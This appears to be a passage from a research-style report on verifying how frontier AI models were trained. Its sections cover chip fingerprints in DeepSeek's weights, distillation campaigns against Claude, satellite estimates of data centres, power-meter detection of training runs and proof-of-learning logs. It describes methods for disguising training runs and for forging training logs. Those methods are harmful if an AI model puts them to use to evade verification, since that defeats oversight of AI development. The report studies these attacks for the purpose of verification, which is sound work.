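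Others thought that DeepSeek was moving to Chinese chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend series. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites a report by the Chinese news site 36Kr that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its software from Nvidia to Ascend. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and assumed that these were Hoppers. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey of heavily downloaded models as of May 2026, notes that many reports had DeepSeek training on Ascend, but that DeepSeek had not disclosed this in its technical reports or model cards. In the spring of 2026, outside accounts variously named Blackwell, Hopper and Ascend chips, and DeepSeek had confirmed none of them.

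Much of the confusion came from mixing up training with serving (running the finished model for users). Most public statements about V4 and Huawei concern serving. Huawei confirmed on 24 April that its Ascend clusters would support V4. DeepSeek wrote that a shortage of high-end computing was limiting the service for V4-Pro, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume. It had also given Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, several weeks with the model before release. According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, chipmakers use such access to make sure a new model runs efficiently on their hardware.

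Serving a model is also easier on the hardware than training it. To train V3, DeepSeek kept 2,048 chips working together for nearly two months. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which is mainly about serving models on Huawei's machines, reports that DeepSeek served V3 and R1 by splitting the work among groups of 32 H800s that read the user's text and groups of 144 that write the reply. If one group fails, the others carry on. A chip can therefore be good at serving a model long before anyone has managed to pretrain one of that size on it.

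*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how another team post-trained the V4 models on an Ascend cluster three months after their release. DeepSeek could presumably have done part of its own post-training on Ascend chips too, but this is little evidence of where it pretrained the models.

### A trace in the starting weights

The first technical evidence came in November 2026 from Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Its paper, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, uses only the models' published weights.

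A program generates a model's random starting weights from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same random numbers. To fill billions of weights quickly, a GPU divides the work among parallel threads, each with its own sequence of numbers, which take turns filling positions in the row of weights. According to *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026), an H800 uses 270,336 threads, one type of Blackwell (the B200 and B300) uses 303,104, and another (the GB200 and GB300) uses 311,296. An H800 and a B200 therefore put the same numbers in a different order. The first thread's second number lands in position 270,337 on an H800 but in position 303,105 on a B200.

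Training erases most, but not all, traces of a model's starting weights. Weights for tokens that never appeared in the training data keep their starting values almost exactly, and the others keep a faint correlation with theirs. Unemployment Labs tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, chose the one that best matched the surviving pattern, and tested it on weights it had kept out of the search. DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper, V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. Unemployment Labs also reproduced the V4-Flash match on a real Blackwell chip.

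With so many combinations, some will match by chance. Unemployment Labs expected the best chance match to reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation). For the six models it linked to Blackwell, which come from four Chinese companies, the strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. It also tested 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the results matched the developers' statements every time.

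Other researchers have found that starting values survive in this way. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an AI solver that recovered a network's random seed from weights that training had not changed. In one instance, 833 such values were enough to identify the seed uniquely. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that trained models still matched their own random starting points and not others, but those models were trained on only about 10 billion tokens, compared with 33 trillion for V4-Pro.

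One other chip, AMD's MI300X, which is also restricted, could have left the same pattern as a Blackwell if configured to use the same number of threads. The two makers' chips round one calculation slightly differently, so Unemployment Labs checked 377 values in V4-Flash where the results should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result on 363 and AMD's on none. The test was inconclusive for V4-Pro, but to use MI300Xs, DeepSeek would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way, which seems very unlikely.

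A more important limitation is that the pattern shows only which chip created the starting weights, and DeepSeek could have moved them to other chips for training. A company with Blackwells would have little apparent reason to create the weights on them and then train on something else. But a company hiding its Blackwells could create the weights on Hoppers and then train on Blackwells, which takes almost no extra effort. A Blackwell pattern is therefore much stronger evidence of which chips did the training than a Hopper pattern. If the American official was right that DeepSeek would remove the indicators, DeepSeek missed this one, and other developers now know to look for it.

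The Hopper result for V3 is weaker still, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern. It can't show whether DeepSeek used the chips it named or the banned H100s that Wang suspected.

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwells each run would have needed, by dividing the operations by the chips' speed at 35% utilisation. It got 1,000 to 1,500 for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro, with much wider ranges around both. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, against the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. This repeats the earlier consistency check and isn't independent confirmation, because the calculation takes its token count from DeepSeek and assumes a utilisation almost equal to the one DeepSeek's hours imply.

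### From chips to smuggling

DeepSeek could have trained V4 on Blackwells without smuggling them. The weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a worry in June that Chinese companies had acquired the chips through foreign subsidiaries. Chinese companies could also work with data centres in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. According to *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026), the Commerce Department did not announce rules against this until 16 November 2026, nearly seven months after V4 came out.

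The evidence that restricted chips reach China in general is better. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips. Part of its evidence is public trade data. China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it sends them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests they were AI servers, although the same customs category includes ordinary ones.

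None of this identifies a buyer. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 chips, and V4-Pro's cluster is estimated at about 0.3% of that. A single training run is therefore far too small to find in trade data, though the data can show that a country has undeclared compute.

### Distillation

The other accusation is that DeepSeek trained its models partly on the outputs of American models. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this, but it published none. In February 2026 it wrote to the House committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions.

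Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It attributed over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million to MiniMax. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

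Anthropic found the campaigns by looking at its customers' behaviour. Unlike ordinary users, who ask about many things, these accounts sent huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a few abilities. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces training examples for a reasoning model. Others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude the grader for reinforcement learning. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

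Anthropic's records are strong evidence for anyone who can see them, but only Anthropic holds them, and it hasn't published them. They end when Claude sends its reply, so what the customer did with the reply is a reasonable inference from the prompts. The records also don't show how much difference the replies made. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek collected about 300 million tokens, roughly 0.001% of V4-Pro's pretraining data. That is negligible for pretraining, but it could matter a good deal in post-training, where developers use far less text and choose it more carefully.

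Without the records, an outsider can only examine the suspected copy's answers. When V3 came out, users noticed that it sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. A model distilled from ChatGPT might do that, but so might one trained on web pages where people had posted their ChatGPT conversations. When *Nature* published the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models and said that its web data contained many answers those models had written. Its answers would look the same either way. Wrong answers shared by two models are ambiguous too, as Li's test showed when it linked GPT-5 to Grok-4. A careful copier can also delete every mention of the original model from the data.

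A provider could get better evidence by watermarking its model's answers in advance, slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. Readers don't notice the watermark, but a statistical test can detect it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that a model trained on such text picks up the pattern, and that a test could detect it with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. The test works best with access to the suspect model's weights, which DeepSeek publishes. The provider could then give the key to a third party to run the test, whereas Anthropic can't easily share its customers' account records.

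## Colossus 2 and Horinger: what satellites and power data show about training

The pattern in DeepSeek's weights identifies a type of chip, but not how many chips a company has or where it keeps them. Large clusters need buildings, electricity and cooling, and satellites can photograph much of that. Epoch AI uses such images to estimate the computing capacity of AI data centres. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

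### Counting cooling towers

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building indicates how much power the chips inside can draw. Horinger has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes images from August that showed many cooling towers in two of the zones and very few in the third. Cottier and Bye excluded the third zone, leaving four buildings, because modern AI servers need more than ten times as much power in the same space as average servers.

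Epoch AI uses the number and size of a cooling unit's fans, along with the unit's floor area, to estimate how much heat it can remove, based on specifications for hundreds of products. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) for seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google data centre in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Dividing the cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting gives the IT power, the power available to servers, storage and networking. For the four Horinger buildings, the estimated IT power was 286 MW.

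The images don't show how full the buildings are, so Epoch AI assumed that 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger New Area. It also judged from the images that only three of the four buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower, and others showed coloured ghosts around the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite takes the picture. With both adjustments, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 MW.

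The images also don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, which gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch AI rates a 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents, based on peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and the whole site at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate for Colossus 2 is firmer because SpaceX disclosed chip counts in the filing for its share sale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the filing lists 110,000 Blackwell chips in a first cluster, 110,000 in a second and at least 220,000 in a further expansion, with about 830 MW of server power in total. Epoch AI used the images to check whether SpaceX had built this capacity. By June, the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW, slightly less than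 the 946 MW that Epoch AI lists.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Chips | 113,000 Huawei Ascend | 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 |
| Main basis for the chip count | Cooling equipment and Huawei's sales | SpaceX's filing |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times the power of Horinger but 14 times the computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger's chips. Single systems show a similar gap. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* puts the power draw of Huawei's 384-chip system at about 560 kilowatts, almost four times that of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but by Epoch AI's ratings it has only about 1.6 times the computing capacity.

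Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. The gap is large, but the 7% estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

### How far to trust the power estimate

Epoch AI's cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference figure where one was available. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. These error ranges may be too narrow, since Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. The model also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method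 but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, which makes that step hard for others to repeat.

In the US, air quality permits provide a second source. Data centres usually need one for their diesel backup generators, and the application often lists how many there are and the capacity of each. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures from 139 to 190 MW for the power of each building, and settled on 147 MW.

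Permits can also lag behind construction. In April 2026 campaign groups sued over the gas turbines in Mississippi that power Colossus 2 from across the state border, believing there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some turbines may have arrived between the counts, but an analyst who relied on the lawsuit or the regulator would still have underestimated the site's power.

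### What 100 megawatts could train

The conversion from power to chips is a division:

chips = facility power ÷ (facility overhead × server overhead × watts per chip)

Facility overhead covers cooling and other building equipment. Epoch AI assumes a factor of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Server overhead covers the processors, memory, storage and network equipment that the AI chips need.

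A site with 100 MW of IT power, which excludes facility overhead, can power about 73,000 H100s. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.2 kilowatts with its share of the rest of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for other IT equipment, which brings the total to about 1.37 kilowatts per H100. If the 100 MW were the total for the whole facility, it could power only 52,000 to 61,000 H100s.

In 90 days, 73,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, close to the middle of the hardware range for GPT-4.5. At 100% utilisation in 8-bit format, they could perform 1.1 × 10²⁷.

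That is an upper limit on what one run at the site could have used in 90 days, and the real figure may be far lower. The average AI data centre draws only 60% to 80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI, and developers also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Colossus 2 has three users: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division. Epoch AI notes that arrangements between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret, so an outsider may not know who is using a site or for what.

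Horinger shows how loose the limit can be. Its first AI building, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents, was running by June 2025. At 40% utilisation, that building alone could have done the 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations of DeepSeek V4-Pro's pretraining in about 15 days, and could have repeated them many times before the model came out in April 2026. But the marks in V4-Pro's weights point to Blackwells, not Ascends.

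The limit for a single site can also be too low, because a developer can divide a run among several sites. To bound the whole run, a rival state would have to add up the limits for all the sites the developer could use, including rented ones.

### Dating a run from construction

Satellite images can show when a company cleared the land, put on the roofs, installed the cooling and started the equipment. The last image in which a building was not yet ready is the most useful for dating a training run, because a run that needed the building must have started later.

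SpaceX began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. The turbines in Mississippi were not fully connected on 8 September but appeared to be by 19 October. Epoch AI takes this as the start of the first cluster. A training run at this site that needed more than the first cluster's 278,000 H100-equivalents could not have begun until the second cluster was running, around April 2026. At Horinger the images are further apart. Building 4 still had a crane over it on 5 March 2026 and was running on 12 May, so its start date is uncertain by up to 68 days.

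Satellite images only loosely limit estimates of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. SpaceX's figures imply about 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per Blackwell, so a 147 MW building at Abilene would hold roughly 50,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* judged that two buildings there were probably fully operational on 26 September 2025. If Abilene is the Texas site where OpenAI says it trained Astra, the 100,000 GPUs the company mentioned were in place more than eleven months before the release. At 40% of 16-bit peak speed, they could have done about 2.9 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, over ten times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. The training run could have used any amount up to that total.

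The dates can still rule out some accounts of a training run. In Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, no single site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents until September 2024. This adds to the doubt about the high end of the GPT-4.5 range, 100,000 H100s from spring 2024, unless OpenAI used several sites. But Epoch AI's dataset is incomplete, and a developer can start a run in one place, save a checkpoint and continue on newer chips elsewhere. The date a site was energised therefore gives only the earliest time its chips could have joined the run, which may be after the run began.

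### Telling training from serving

Vapour and moving fans show that a building is running, as do the thermal drone images Epoch AI sometimes uses, but none of these show what the chips are computing. Heat is a poor guide to that because the cooling water evens out the few-second changes that best distinguish training from serving.

Training and serving can look different in a site's power use over a day. Power use for serving rises and falls with user demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes fleets of servers speeding up together when millions of people open an AI assistant at the start of the workday. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. However, an operator could run experiments at night to fill the gaps in customer demand, so a flat load is weak evidence of training.

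Training has a clearer signature in power use over seconds. Roughly once a second, thousands of chips finish computing their parts of an update to the weights and pause together to exchange results, so power drops. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that a training site's power can fall from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and recover as quickly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which the chips' power use peaked together during training, leaving only about 3% of the power supply spare, compared with about 21% during serving.

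Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect this rhythm. They simulated a site where one job took 90% of the AI load and several small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in half of the simulations and serving in the other half. The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so they used a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. They set the detection threshold to give false alarms on 1% of five-minute recordings without a large training run.

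The detector caught at least 96% of the recordings with a training run, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. The detection rate of a simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm fell from 98% to 59% with slight drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so a utility meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would not work.

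Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways in which an operator might disguise the run. Only an extremely irregular schedule worked well. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute recordings, but when they combined the evidence from a whole day, they still caught 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The irregularity also slowed learning. In a small experiment, training a model to the same level took 93% more compute. That model had 30 million parameters, about 22,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so the extra compute needed for a frontier run could be quite different.

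There are several reasons to doubt that the detector would do as well at a real site:

- All the power data were simulated. The training part followed published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the serving part themselves and have not compared it with a real site.
- Some honest work also has a regular rhythm, such as running a large batch of tests on a finished model. The detector finds the rhythm, and somebody still has to find out what caused it.
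- A battery between the meter and the chips could smooth the signal away. Epoch AI's images show a battery facility at Colossus 2, and a site may well have one for ordinary reasons. The inspector would then need a second meter on the other side of the battery.

Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, because generating the model's attempts is the same work as serving. Kimpson and colleagues designed the detector for runs in which all the chips work in step, so it might miss much of this generation.

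Measurements taken closer to the chips are also accurate, and they come from real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used the readings that chips report about themselves and reached 98.2%, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. Both methods need access to individual chips, and the second also relies on readings from hardware that the operator controls.

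Other signals are no easier to get from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the number format as an unreliable sign of training, because developers now train in low precision too. Watching whether the weights change in memory is more promising, but it requires monitoring inside the machines. The same goes for tapping the network links between chips. Traffic on the lines leaving the building could show that a site serves customers, but it couldn't rule out training there as well.

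Inspectors can use a power meter only in a state that has agreed to let them in. A government that refuses inspections won't let a rival clamp a meter on its data centre, and a satellite can't replace the meter because it can't measure power second by second.

### Sites that nobody has found

Epoch AI estimates that its dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Few operators are trying to hide their sites. Most of the remaining capacity is probably missing because Epoch AI starts from news reports, company announcements and other databases, gives priority to large sites, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

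Small sites are the most obvious gap. Epoch AI warns that many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported for V3 would need about 3 MW, a tenth of what one of Google's Omaha towers can cool. The cluster that Unemployment Labs estimated for V4-Pro would need about 5 MW. Either would fit in an ordinary building that analysts would have no reason to look at. A run on 100,000 Blackwells needs about 220 MW, so to hide it a developer would have to split it across many sites and connect them well enough to train together.

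Some large sites are hard to assess even though nobody has deliberately disguised them. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. In China, operators often put a roof over the substation, which hides one of the three features that Epoch AI uses to tell a data centre from a warehouse.

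Epoch AI's method does not cover underground or deliberately disguised sites, and there seems to be no published trial in which analysts searched for deliberately hidden data centres. An underground site would still need electricity and a way to get rid of heat, but it might release the heat into a river or the sea instead of through rows of fans. Nobody knows how often a search would find such a site, which is one reason treaty proposals add inspections and chip registers to satellite images.

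## Proof-of-learning: the training log as evidence, and the attacks on it

Satellite images and power meters can show that a site was able to carry out a training run, but not that the run produced a particular model. The developer's training transcript, or log, could show that, but it is good evidence only if faking it is harder than producing it honestly. Much of the research on training transcripts consists of attempts to fake them.

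Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using the training log as proof of training, mainly to protect against model theft. If somebody steals a model's weights and claims to have trained it, the real developer can produce a log and the thief, supposedly, can't. The proposal was also meant for companies that spread training over other people's computers and want to know whether those computers did the work. The log therefore has to show both that somebody did the computation and who did it first.

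### What the developer logs

Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights using one batch of examples. The developer trains as usual and records four things along the way:

- the weights, saved every k steps
- a list of the examples used in each step
- a hash of those examples, so that nobody can swap them later
- the settings, such as the model's design and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights

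The developer then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a date. The date is meant to show who had the log first, because a thief who copies it can only publish it later.

If the run started from an older model's weights, the developer must supply that model's log too, and so on back to randomly initialized weights. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present the stolen weights as the starting point. The chain of logs would also show which earlier model a new one comes from. But each added log raises the chance that the verifier rejects an honest developer. If it accepts an honest log 95% of the time, it accepts all the logs in an honest chain of four only 81% of the time.

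### What the verifier replays

The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. Jia and colleagues used a standard statistical test that compares the weights in each layer with the distribution the developer says they came from. On two small image-recognition networks, the test detected training after an average of seven steps for one and one step for the other.

The verifier then loads a checkpoint from the log, repeats the next k steps with the same examples and settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint in the log. The segment passes if

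distance(replayed weights, logged weights) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets in advance.

Replaying every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier replays only a few segments from each epoch (one pass through the training data), choosing those in which the weights changed the most. Suppose a thief trains a fresh model for a short while, then jumps to the stolen weights and continues training from there. Only the jump is false, so a verifier who replayed 200 random steps from a log of 78,000 would have a 1 in 390 chance of checking it. But the jump is far larger than any real training step, so a verifier who starts with the largest changes finds it immediately.

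The tolerance is necessary because no two runs are exactly the same. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order. Each step starts from the result of the last, so the differences grow. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 (10 classes), and the larger ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Each dataset has 50,000 tiny training images, and each network went through its dataset 200 times. The table gives the largest gap between a replay and the log, as a share of the distance between two independently trained models.

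| What they replayed | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step separately | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with the software's reproducible mode on | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Replaying a whole run from the same starting weights, with the same examples in the same order, produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The software's reproducible mode helped with only one of the two networks, and it made training slower and the model less accurate. Only replaying in short segments kept the gap small for both.

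Short segments need many checkpoints. Jia and colleagues found that one checkpoint per epoch, which developers often save anyway, kept the gap well below that between unrelated models. But each epoch then has only one segment, so replaying one segment per epoch means repeating the entire run. A checkpoint every 12 steps would let the verifier replay one segment per epoch with about 3% of the compute used in training, but the developer would have to store 6,500 checkpoints.

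By the paper's formula, a verifier who replayed that 3% would also need to see 99.8% of the training images, because the segment replayed from each of the 200 epochs uses a different selection of them. For a language model trained in one pass over its data, the verifier would see only about 3%.

### What the first security argument covered

Jia and colleagues conjectured, without a general proof, that faking a log takes at least as much work as training. They considered a thief who has the final weights and tries to run training backwards, finding the weights that came before each step. Checking each backward step takes at least as much work as a training step, and when they tried larger backward steps to save time, the errors grew quickly. The weights they reached also failed the test for a random start.

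They also described a way around their rule for choosing segments. A forger who knows how many segments the verifier will replay could put that many large but genuine ones into each epoch, and the verifier would never replay the rest. They suggested also replaying some random segments, or checking at intervals whether the model's performance was improving as it should.

### Logs made up afterwards

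The conjecture failed within months. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a forger can make up the checkpoints first and then choose data to fit them, without recovering the real path to the final weights or finding another honest one. The attack altered the training images very slightly, so that the verifier's replay from each invented checkpoint landed close enough to the next one to pass. The altered images looked the same as the originals. The technique comes from research on fooling image-recognition programs with changes that people can't see.

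The hashes in the log don't prevent this, because the forger publishes hashes of images that were already altered.

Their simplest attack, which tried to reach the stolen weights in a single jump at the end, didn't work. On CIFAR-10 the gap was 0.28 of the distance between unrelated models, compared with 0.03 for an honest log. The versions that worked used invented checkpoints so close together that the distance between neighbours was smaller than the tolerance, δ. For the most efficient version, the table shows how many training steps a forged log needed to pass, and how many it could have before it took longer to make than an honest one.

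| Model and data | Steps in the honest log | Steps needed to pass | Steps before forging is slower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 | 18,000 |

If forging time grows in proportion to the length of the log, the shortest successful forgery took about a sixth of the honest training time on CIFAR-10, more than a third on CIFAR-100 and about 3% on the ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues also made forgeries on their slowest chip in less time than honest training took on their fastest.

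The forger needs a verifier who has never seen the dataset, since anyone with the original images could spot the changes. This is a reasonable assumption for a frontier model, whose developer keeps the data secret. In another test, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in two, trained the honest model on one half and built the forgery from the other. The forgery still passed, and the verifier had no original images to compare with the altered ones.

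### The original group's response

Fang, Jia and other members of the original team replied in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*. They accepted that the scheme had weaknesses but disputed the experiments. Even for honest logs, the gaps in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than their own. They could get such small gaps only by training and replaying on the same machine, so they suspected Zhang's team had done this, which would give a forger an unrealistic advantage.

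Their other objection was that the verifier is supposed to choose the checkpoint interval. The attack paper used 100 steps, which allows a generous tolerance. With 10 steps, the attack failed on CIFAR-100. They concluded that the problems were "easily addressed" if developers published only hashes of their data, so that a forger had no images to start from.

The point about the interval is a good one. The point about hiding the data is harder to accept, because the forger in the split CIFAR-10 test used none of the images from the honest run. It soon failed, because the same group found an attack that takes less computation and needs no training data.

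### A cheaper attack from the same group

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that Zhang's team had underestimated the problem. They separately broke the tolerance and the choice of segments, the two parts of the check that reduce the verifier's work.

The tolerance has a fixed size, which must be large enough to accept the noise from replaying an honest log. If a step changes the weights by less than that noise, the verifier can't tell it from a correct step, whatever data the log lists. A log made up entirely of such steps passes even if the verifier replays every one. A smaller tolerance would make the verifier reject honest logs.

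This attack involves no training. For each segment, the forger does about as much arithmetic as running the model once on a batch of images. An honest segment of 100 steps takes about 300 times as much, and by Fang and colleagues' count, Zhang's original method takes at least 43,000 times as much. Zhang's team could save time overall only because their forged logs were much shorter than honest ones. The new attack worked on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 with the same datasets as before, and its gaps were smaller and more consistent.

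The second attack exploited the weakness that the 2021 paper had described. The forger does genuine training only in the segments that the verifier will choose, and invents the others. The verifier replayed the five segments with the largest changes in each epoch, and these were always the five genuine ones. If the log had a checkpoint every 10 steps, an epoch would have 39 segments, so the forger would do about an eighth of the work of honest training.

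Fully repairing either weakness requires solving an open problem. Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a best tolerance, the smallest one that still accepts a given share of honest steps. But calculating it would require a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, which doesn't exist. They suggested making the tolerance proportional to the size of the step, which would at least catch steps that barely change the model's weights. Choosing segments well is just as hard. The verifier would need a small set of segments that can't all be right if any other segment is wrong, and finding such a set requires knowing which steps in a run depend on which others.

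### Is there an honest shortcut?

The attacks so far produce logs of training that never happened. An attacker might instead do real training that reaches the stolen weights with less compute than the original run used. The log would pass any check, however strict, because every step in it would be correct. Whether knowing the final weights helps an attacker find such a shorter run is an open problem.

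Fang and colleagues tried three ways to find a training path to the stolen weights, and all failed. They first looked at the order of the training data, checking every image from a fresh starting point and again after 200 epochs. No image would have brought the weights closer to the stolen ones. They then tried to create new data, but improving the model's performance conflicted with moving it closer to the stolen weights. Finally, they designed a special rule for updating the weights. It moved the model steadily closer, but the model was still far away after as much computation as honest training takes.

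These failures offer some reassurance about small networks, but not proof. A forger may not need the exact weights, since a different model that behaves the same way could be just as valuable. How easily someone can make such a copy depends on the smallest number of examples from which one model can learn to imitate another, which is also an unsolved problem.

The assumptions behind this work are too optimistic for checking a frontier developer. The 2021 scheme protects a model's owner against a thief who wants to spend less than the owner did. A developer who wants to conceal how it trained its own model already has the final weights, the data and every real checkpoint. It can publish a false log on the day of the release, so the log's date doesn't show that it is genuine. A state trying to evade a treaty might also be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

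### Two datasets, one model

Such a developer may want to hide what the model learned from. A log that replays correctly doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the listed data could have produced the weights. Fang and colleagues point to earlier findings that different batches of data can produce the same change in the weights, so two logs with different data can both appear to lead to one model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* reports that Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, in *Forgeability and Membership Inference Attacks* (2022), gave a method for forging data that appears, on replay, to lead from one chosen checkpoint to another.

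In the simplest example, which needs no specially crafted data, a developer could name the finished model as its own starting point and report a run with no steps. The verifier would reject this log because the starting weights don't look random. But Zhang and colleagues found a way to choose starting weights that pass the statistical test for randomness and lie unusually close to the final ones.

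### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set out to solve this harder problem in 2023. In their scheme, proof-of-training-data, the developer has to convince the verifier of exactly which data produced the weights. If this works, the verifier can also calculate the training compute by counting the tokens and applying the counting formula. The scheme is meant to resist any forger with realistic resources, including one who spends more than the training cost.

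One protocol stops the developer from freely choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer hashes the whole dataset, and the hash, together with a short number the developer chooses, becomes the seed for both. The verifier can repeat the calculation and check that the log matches.

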